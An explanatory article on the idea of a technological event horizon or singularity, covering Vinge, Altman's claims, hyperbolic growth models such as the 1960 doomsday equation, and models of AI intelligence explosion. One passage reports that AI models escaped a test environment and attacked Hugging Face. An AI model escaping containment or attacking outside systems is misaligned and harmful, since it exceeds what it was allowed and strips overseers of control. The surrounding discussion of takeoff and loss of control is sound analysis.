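# The technological event horizon: whether accelerating change can be foreseen, slowed or steered

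## What people mean by a technological event horizon

A technological event horizon is a supposed threshold in the development of technology, usually the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The name comes from the physics of black holes, and writers use it to make two claims. Some mean that people before the threshold cannot predict what happens after it (the opacity sense). Others mean that nobody can stop or reverse the process after the threshold (the no-return sense). Writers who make either claim usually also make an older and broader one, that technological change keeps getting faster because it drives further change.

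Most of the argument today concerns artificial intelligence, and a few terms recur in it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train such models by running an enormous calculation over text and other data, and the amount of calculation is called training compute. Superintelligence means an AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The cause usually proposed for a takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion".

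### The horizon and the singularity in physics

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape. Its edge is the event horizon, and the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), is the surface formed by the points of no return. Someone watching from a safe distance never sees a falling traveller cross it. The traveller's signals arrive at longer and longer intervals, and she seems to freeze just above the horizon and fade. She notices nothing unusual. No instrument she carries could locate the horizon, even in principle, because its current position depends on what falls into the hole in the future.

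A black hole's singularity lies deeper inside than its event horizon. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving finite values, as 1/x does at x = 0. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space and time can grow without limit along the path of a traveller who falls in, and that path ends after a finite time on her watch. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory breaks down there.

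### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" was applied to technology before "horizon" was, and it seems to have come from mathematics. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the computing pioneer, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The only record of the conversation is that one sentence, in Ulam's words. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function's values come arbitrarily close to every number. Ulam did not mention black holes or intelligent machines in the remark.

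Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces. The following January he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". So the original comparison was with the centre of a black hole rather than the event horizon at its edge, and Vinge chose it because nobody can see in. As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate far ahead with any realism, and that an author who set a story more than a century away needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

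Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the idea the form most later writers cite. He defined the Singularity as the change that follows when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. He thought this could happen through computers, through networks that "wake up", through very close links between people and machines, or through biology. He reasoned that such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds. His best analogy was the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected the next step to be about as large. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

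Vinge thought von Neumann had meant that ordinary progress would become too fast to follow. Vinge's own idea depended on superhuman intelligence, without which he thought people would merely get a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed.

Vinge softened his claim about how much can be known beyond the horizon. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived in Elon University's database of old predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In slides for a talk ten years later, Vinge (2005) wrote only that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, and added that nothing need become infinite. The first claim would make forecasting pointless, while the second would only make it harder.

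The 1993 essay also makes a no-return claim. Vinge expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and held that nobody could prevent it. He argued that it was unpreventable because of competition between rivals, not because of what the word "singularity" means. But he also wrote that people are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the conditions in which the runaway begins.

Other writers added the event horizon to the metaphor. In *The Singularity*, Stewart Brand (1999) described the collapsing star, the horizon and the singularity, and observed that people now treated events "beyond the imagined event horizon" as unknowable. Brand, who had co-founded the Long Now Foundation to encourage long-term thinking, disliked the effect on people, because haste starts to look like a virtue when nobody believes they can see ahead. He assumed that humanity would somehow dodge the Singularity,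 and that one way to do it was to warn about it early and start building in correctives.

### "We are past the event horizon"

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side" (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, 2025). That June he opened *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

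Altman did not explain which property of a horizon he had in mind, and the rest of the essay fits poorly with the idea that the future cannot be seen. He forecast that systems able to work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He granted that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he also wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's wall. His case that takeoff had begun was fairly modest. Scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and AI researchers were among those using it. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code with no human involved.

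Others read the sentence differently. AI News (2025) reported that Altman had declared a new era from which "there's no turning back", a phrase that does not appear in his essay. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, gave the horizon a third meaning, the point at which AI begins to improve itself. He described a burst of speculation on social media about what OpenAI might have discovered, alongside accusations of shameless hype, and placed Altman in the "slow" or at least "slowish" camp on takeoff. Vinge's 2005 slides had already distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and may leave people disagreeing even about when it started, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning.

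A year later the claims were bolder. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already spoken of standing in the singularity's "foothills". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) concluded that the people building frontier AI increasingly believe they have passed the event horizon. It also noted that humans still chose research goals and checked results, so full recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

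The sceptics were often answering different claims. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, considered whether people still had control. He said the models had broken out while pursuing a task that people had set them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so feeling that you are at a critical moment is no evidence that you are.

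Altman reassures readers in his essay that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. If so, the shape of the curve gives no reason to place a horizon at June 2025 or any other date, because every point on an exponential looks like every other. A threshold could still exist at a particular level of capability, such as when machines outperform people at AI research, but that would need separate evidence.

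### Opaque, irreversible, or both

Nothing can escape a black hole, including light, so nobody outside can see in. No comparable law in technology links being unable to see ahead with being unable to turn back, yet writers routinely treat the two as if they went together. The Live Science article describes the singularity as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict, and some paragraphs later as "the point of no return". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) includes both ideas in its definition, as the point at which humans can no longer predict or control the acceleration.

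Being able to predict a process is different from being able to stop it. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played in the 1990s, a weaker player could not have predicted its next move, but anyone standing near the machine could have unplugged it. Astronomers predict solar eclipses to the second but cannot prevent them. Likewise, a physicist could have told the traveller before she entered the black hole that she would reach the singularity, but knowing this would not help her avoid it once she was inside.

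The difference between a process people can't foresee and one they can't stop matters for deciding what to do. If people can stop AI development but can't foresee where it leads, they have reason to be careful, and stopping remains an option. If they can foresee where it leads but can't stop it, the useful work is preparation. Even a process that nobody can stop may leave room for choice, just as a canoeist who has passed the last landing place above the rapids can still choose a route through them. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) takes roughly this view. It asks whether humanity is reaching a point of no return and argues that the world beyond it will depend on how people develop AI now.

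The position of a black hole's event horizon depends on what happens later, and so does the truth of a claim that technology has passed a horizon, in the sense of a point of no return. If governments stopped AI development in 2030, that would mean we had not passed such a point in 2025. Anyone who says today that we have passed it is therefore predicting that every later attempt to stop will fail. Altman's essay contains no argument for that prediction.

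### Three schools that disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, complained that people were mashing separate theories into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the theories into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as in the past. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

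Yudkowsky used the label "event horizon" for Vinge's school of thought. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that improving on them will make the future different in kind. In the strong version, the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as that mind to know what it would do.

The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Technology comes from intelligence, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

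The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky points out that using Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that nobody can predict anything past the arrival of superhuman minds. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since progress would no longer follow the old curve once faster minds were doing the research. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because the claim that intelligence will shoot up to superintelligence is a fairly detailed prediction about what happens after the threshold.

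None of the three schools is defined by the claim that there is a point of no return. The intelligence explosion comes closest, because a fast enough takeoff would leave people no time to react. Vinge's 1993 essay draws on all three: it bases its timing on hardware trends, takes the idea of runaway self-improvement from Good, and argues that we can't predict what follows because superhuman minds would be too strange to us. A reader can accept any one of these ideas and reject the others.

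### The questions underneath

The idea of a technological event horizon raises five questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. Does technological change accelerate without limit, or does the acceleration eventually end? How much, if anything, could people predict about the world after superhuman machines arrive? Can governments and companies halt development if they decide to? If they cannot or will not, can they still steer it towards some technologies and away from others? Can forecasters see far enough ahead, and explain what they see clearly enough, for people to prepare?

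## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

The claim that technological change accelerates without limit has a precise mathematical version. Some growth formulas reach infinity on a date that can be calculated, and researchers have fitted them to historical data on population and economic output. The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, has passed.

### How growth can finish in finite time

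Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Savings that earn 7% a year double about every ten years, whether the account holds $100 or $1 million. The balance gets very large, but it never becomes infinite.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity gets bigger. Suppose a quantity doubles in one year, again in the next six months, again in the next three, and so on. These times add up to two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2), so infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the quantity passes every finite size before the two years are up.

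One equation covers both cases:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, a sets the speed, and b is the strength of the feedback from size to growth. Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of a·x^b. If b is zero, the rate is the same at every size and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, bigger means faster. Starting from size x0 at time t0, the solution is

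1/x^b = 1/x0^b − a·b·(t − t0)

The right-hand side falls in a straight line. It hits zero, and x becomes infinite, at

t = t0 + 1/(a·b·x0^b)

With x0 = 1, a = 1/2 and b = 1, this is exactly two years, as in the doubling example. Weaker feedback postpones the date, but the curve still reaches infinity in finite time for any b above zero.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Demographers usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The Illinois group suggested that people might be different, because they can communicate and cooperate. More people could then mean better technology, and so faster growth. They fitted a curve with this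 feedback to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%, and the paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Naming a day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The forecast in the subtitle was conditional, though, with population approaching infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia.

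*Doomsday Friday*, a post Pielke (2026) wrote for that day, calculates what the formula gives for later years. The results appear here beside the real figures.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | nearly 8 billion |
| Start of 2026 | more than 200 billion | about 8.3 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

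The curve forecast world population very well for thirty years. Mathematicians and demographers had written to *Science* to call the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But the curve beat the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low, as the economist Javier Birchenall wrote in an essay covered by Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily says the real population fell behind the curve around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994.

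The acceleration had stopped long before that. World population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the predicted date, which gives about 1.5% for 1963. Population was therefore growing faster than the curve required, and the excess kept the total ahead of the curve for three decades after the growth rate began to fall. By 1990 the curve required growth of 2.7% a year, but the actual rate was below 2%.

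World population reached one billion around 1800, two billion in 1927, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Those doublings took about 127, 47 and 48 years, but the formula predicted only 23 years for the last one. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

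The error came from misreading the source of the growth. Women were not having many more children, but sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease were keeping more of them alive. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that this could happen only once, because death rates can fall only so far. Parents whose children survive also tend to have fewer of them. Von Foerster had called for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of population thermostat, and suggested heavy taxes on large families as one way to run it. In *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev pointed out that people already seem to have one built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

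Most of what people wrote for the anniversary was good-humoured. Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where many were thinking about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Birchenall calculated that if the world's population shrank at Japan's current rate of 0.77% a year, the last person would be gone on 5 May 3108. He meant this as a warning against treating today's falling birth rates as a law of nature, which would repeat von Foerster's mistake in the opposite direction.

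### Why more people might mean faster growth

The doomsday equation has a decent theory behind it, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993). An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces ideas twice as fast. For most of history, when technology improved, population grew until incomes were back near subsistence. Together, these two effects imply that the growth rate of population should be proportional to its size, which is the equation above with b = 1.

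Kremer tested his model against population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population until growth slowed in the later twentieth century. To account for the slowdown, he extended the model so that people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

His other test is more interesting because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If bigger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500, around the time Europeans arrived, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania's technology was behind Australia's, and the people of Flinders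 Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This is good evidence that population size matters to invention, though the sample is only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The same feedback appears in Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The physicist Victor Yakovenko wrote one equation in which knowledge raises population growth and another in which people add to knowledge in proportion to what they already have. Combined, they give

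dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once N is large, the second term takes over and the curve heads for infinity on a date. Ediev, who thought the doomsday model could never have worked as a forecast, nevertheless accepted that it may have captured this feedback between people and knowledge.

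### One curve, or several

Using newer data covering 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko found distinct phases of growth, whereas von Foerster had treated two thousand years as a single process. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, taking some three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gradually. Around 1700 the number of people added each year quadrupled relative to the old trend, and from then until about 2000 growth was close to hyperbolic, following a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributed the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

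The date is also less certain than von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years suggests. Yakovenko recounts an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. All three fit decently, with larger exponents for later dates (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14). Yakovenko argued that data since 2000 rule out the later two, but only if the curve bends away from infinity the way his own formula does.

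That formula is still an extrapolation, but it replaces the singularity with a symmetrical curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations estimate for 2026, about 8.3 billion, is already above that peak, and the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as Pielke notes. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but that would explain only a small discrepancy, not a gap of fifty years in the date of the peak.

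The economist Robin Hanson's "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000) centers on breaks like the one around 1700. Hanson found that a few exponentials in succession could account for a series of estimates of world output over two million years. He identified three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplying world output by a few hundred before the next took over. Over a long enough span, such a sequence looks much like one hyperbolic curve, but it never reaches infinity. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested a new mode within the next century, in which the economy would double in days instead of years. He was right to be cautious, since the pattern rests on only two transitions.

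David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve with a better statistical method in "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020). Von Foerster had treated every departure from his curve as a measurement error. Roodman allowed for real shocks, such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects persist because the next year's growth starts from wherever the shock left the economy. His model therefore produces a range of possible futures, each with a probability. When he fitted it to gross world product (the total output of the world economy) since 10,000 BCE, the median blow-up year was 2047. He estimated b at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

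Growth over the last sixty years has not followed that rule. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, so the growth rate should have roughly tripled. Instead it fell from around 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in the 2010s. Scott Alexander, in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio, argued that the long acceleration ended in this period because higher output no longer led to more people, and so to more inventors. He added that AI might restart the feedback if money could buy artificial researchers, though whether it would depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

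All of these fits also rely on early population figures that scholars reconstructed from archaeology and a lot of educated guessing. Economists usually estimate ancient output by multiplying those figures by an income near subsistence, so the output series largely repeats the population series. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made this objection in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020), and concluded that the early data aren't good enough to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a series of separate exponentials. Von Foerster's group tried to remove estimates that merely copied one another, which helps avoid counting one guess twice but doesn't make the guess more accurate.

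The two readings lead to different forecasts. If one feedback has been at work for twelve thousand years, the recent slowdown looks like a pause in a durable trend. If growth jumped a few times for particular reasons, past growth is little help in predicting when the next jump will come, or whether there will be one. Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, pointed out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

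### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known statement of the accelerating-change school. He set it out in a 2001 essay, expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and applied it to technology in general. His best evidence came from computing. The amount of calculation that $1,000 could buy had risen for about a century, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When one technology reached its limits, another replaced it. He estimated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

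Despite the word "singularity", Kurzweil's curves stay finite on every date. They are exponential, or exponential with a growth rate that itself rises. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. His choice of date assumes that amounts of computation translate into amounts of intelligence.

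The physicist Theodore Modis, who had reviewed the book for a forecasting journal, answered that natural growth is never exponential for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, relied on the logistic curve, or S-curve, in which growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left below a ceiling M:

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Here α sets the steepness and t0 is the midpoint. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculated that the difference reaches 15% only when the curve is at about 13% of its ceiling, so by the time anyone can see the bend, only a roughly sevenfold increase remains. By his estimate, a trend starts to have a serious impact on society at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. It can then grow by a factor of at most 14, which is far short of runaway growth.

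Kurzweil's reply, which Modis reports fairly, is that individual technologies do saturate, but new S-curves replace them and the overall trend continues. Modis objected that the cascade must itself follow a larger S-curve. That is surely true in the end, since the Earth is finite, but without knowing where the ceiling is, we can't use it to show that growth will slow in any particular decade.

People who fit S-curves to a trend that is still rising have to guess its ceiling, and they can miss by as much as people who fit exponentials. Modis set his ceilings too low. He expected Moore's law to yield less than an eightfold increase in transistors per chip from the level of about 2012. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and in 2024 Nvidia announced a processor with 208 billion, though it joined two pieces of silicon. Modis also expected internet use to level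 off at 72% of Americans, and at 33% outside the United States and the European Union within a decade. More than 90% of Americans now use it, and so do about two-thirds of people worldwide.

Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's evidence was stronger. Kurzweil had judged his exponential fit to US output by its correlation with the data. Modis pointed out that almost any two rising lines correlate well, and that an S-curve fitted the same data about three times better on a stricter statistical measure. More broadly, he accused Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, careful data checks and estimates of uncertainty.

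These faults matter most for the charts of milestones. Kurzweil plotted lists of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. But people choose the events, and they remember recent history in more detail, so a list might include both the telephone and the computer but only one entry for a million years of stone tools. Suppose a historian in 1800 had picked one turning point from roughly a million years earlier, one from 100,000 years earlier, and others from 10,000, 1,000 and 100. The gaps would shrink just as steadily and would point to a singularity in about 1800.

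Modis, who had compiled milestones himself, argued that if their number grew exponentially, 2025 should have contained more of them than the entire twentieth century. In 2012 he thought such events were already overdue. Whether 2025 contained that many depends on how large an event has to be to count, which neither side had specified in advance.

### Signs in the economic statistics

The economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should look like if information technology were about to set off explosive growth. His paper "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" circulated in 2015 and was published in 2021.

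Nordhaus's main mechanism is the replacement of workers by machines. If machines can replace labour easily enough, people can keep investing in them without running short of workers. Machines then do a growing share of the work, and economic growth can keep accelerating without faster growth in the workforce. Before that happened, capital's share of national income should rise, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus also considered that if information goods became cheaper and consumers shifted most of their spending towards them, the fastest-improving part of the economy would come to dominate the whole.

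Most of his tests came out against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for example, had been slowing. A few trends, including capital's rising share of income, were moving toward a singularity, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the threshold.

These are better tests than fitting a curve to the distant past, because they use good data and each could have given the opposite result. But Nordhaus's data predate the current wave of generative AI, and national statistics would show a change only after the new technology had become a large part of the economy. He showed that no economic explosion was under way in the 2010s, which leaves open whether AI research could speed itself up well before the effects reached the rest of the economy.

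### What a blow-up date shows

No population or economy can be infinite, so a formula that reaches infinity in 2026 must stop describing the world by then, however good the data are. Pielke credits the 1960 paper with showing that growth of that kind had to end within a hundred years, as it did.

The date on which a growth curve reaches infinity is only the latest it can fail. Population growth stopped accelerating about sixty years before the predicted doomsday, and the total fell behind the curve about thirty years before it. Likewise, if Roodman's model stops working, it will do so by 2047, and on the evidence of the last sixty years it may have stopped already.

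The formula also contains no information about what comes next. Population growth slowed because families got smaller, which the equation did not include. A different trend might level off, peak and decline, or accelerate until it reached a physical limit. Roodman took the infinity in his results as a sign that the model left something out. When he let economic activity use up natural resources, the simulated economy could collapse instead of exploding. Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, applied the lesson to AI, saying that current rates of progress may be real and consequential without leading inevitably to endlessly accelerating growth. But the failure of the 1960 curve is poor evidence that AI is about to slow down, because families got smaller for reasons unrelated to software.

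## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Some people expect AI to restart the feedback between inventors and ideas that once sped up population growth, this time with software doing the inventing. A company can run as many copies of the software as its chips allow. But each improvement in AI may not help research enough to bring the next one sooner, since the next one is usually harder to find.

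### Good's argument and its weak step

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in one paragraph of "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
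3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He used "AI" to mean a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Unlike Good, he added a condition to each premise, "absent defeaters", which allowed for exceptions such as a disaster, a loss of interest, or people deliberately preventing it.

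Chalmers's first premise looks much more likely to be true now than it did in 2010. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, observed that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the hardest in mathematics, in 88 hours. But no machine yet outdoes people at every intellectual task, and people still direct most AI research.

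Chalmers argued that getting from AI to AI+ requires building the first human-level machine by a method people can extend. Having a baby produces a human-level intelligence, but people can't extend that method to produce a much more intelligent baby. Today's models are built by training, which companies have improved for years with more computation, more data and better algorithms, so this premise looks sound too.

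The last step is the weak one in both Good's version and Chalmers's. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21%. Chalmers therefore needed what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats this as an open question about returns on investment and describes three outcomes. In a "fizzle", problems get exponentially harder, and millions of copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one copy would. In a "combustion", AI research yields returns similar to those of the human economy, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "explosion", each gain leads to a bigger one.

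Yudkowsky based his case for the explosion partly on evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this argument was heavily oversimplified. It is also weak evidence of how hard it is to improve a machine-learning algorithm, which researchers have now measured directly.

### Harder ideas against more researchers

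Economists describe the contest with a short formula. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computation achieves, and let R be the amount of research going into it. Then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If research effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort. This ratio is called r, the returns to research.

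While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R rises in proportion to A, because software that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with b = λ − β in the equation of the previous section.

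If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of researchers, so the next one takes 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long as the one before. In both cases in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
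|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 29 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | just under 3 years | about 12 years |
| After that | infinite within 4 years of the start | ever slower, with no ceiling |

So a small difference in β determines whether progress runs away or slows down, and nobody has measured β accurately enough to tell which to expect. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that run from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of software. The paper's own preferred estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance that software research alone could keep accelerating at about 50%. The estimates come from years in which companies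 were adding both researchers and chips, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress.

Automation could still be dangerous if r is below 1. Suppose that handing research over to AI immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and that r is 0.8. Progress then slows, but it returns to its old speed only after software efficiency has risen ten-thousandfold. If efficiency had been doubling every six months, that gain would have taken more than six years at the old pace, but it now takes about two and a half. Davidson and colleagues likewise note that an intelligence explosion need not involve any acceleration after the initial jump.

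But the infinity in the left-hand column requires doublings that take a day, then an hour, then a second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also published by Forethought, proves that growth can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model takes about three months. If that stays true, only a limited number of generations fit before any given date, and growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

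Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the delay matters. Its neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of them that came out late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled them every tenth of a second, and Enrico Fermi's team would have had no time to push the control rod back in. AI companies can shorten their own delay, since adjusting an existing model takes much less time than training a new one.

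### What research needs besides researchers

The formula treats research as a single input. In practice, testing an idea for a better training method means training models on chips that other people also want. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each, ten times the labour on the same chips gives only 3.2 times the progress. In the model above, r then falls by half, from 1.25 to about 0.6.

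The penalty may not be that large if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Better software would then reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so they could run more experiments on the chips they already have. But if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers have to test them at full size, and those tests need more computing power as the leading models grow.

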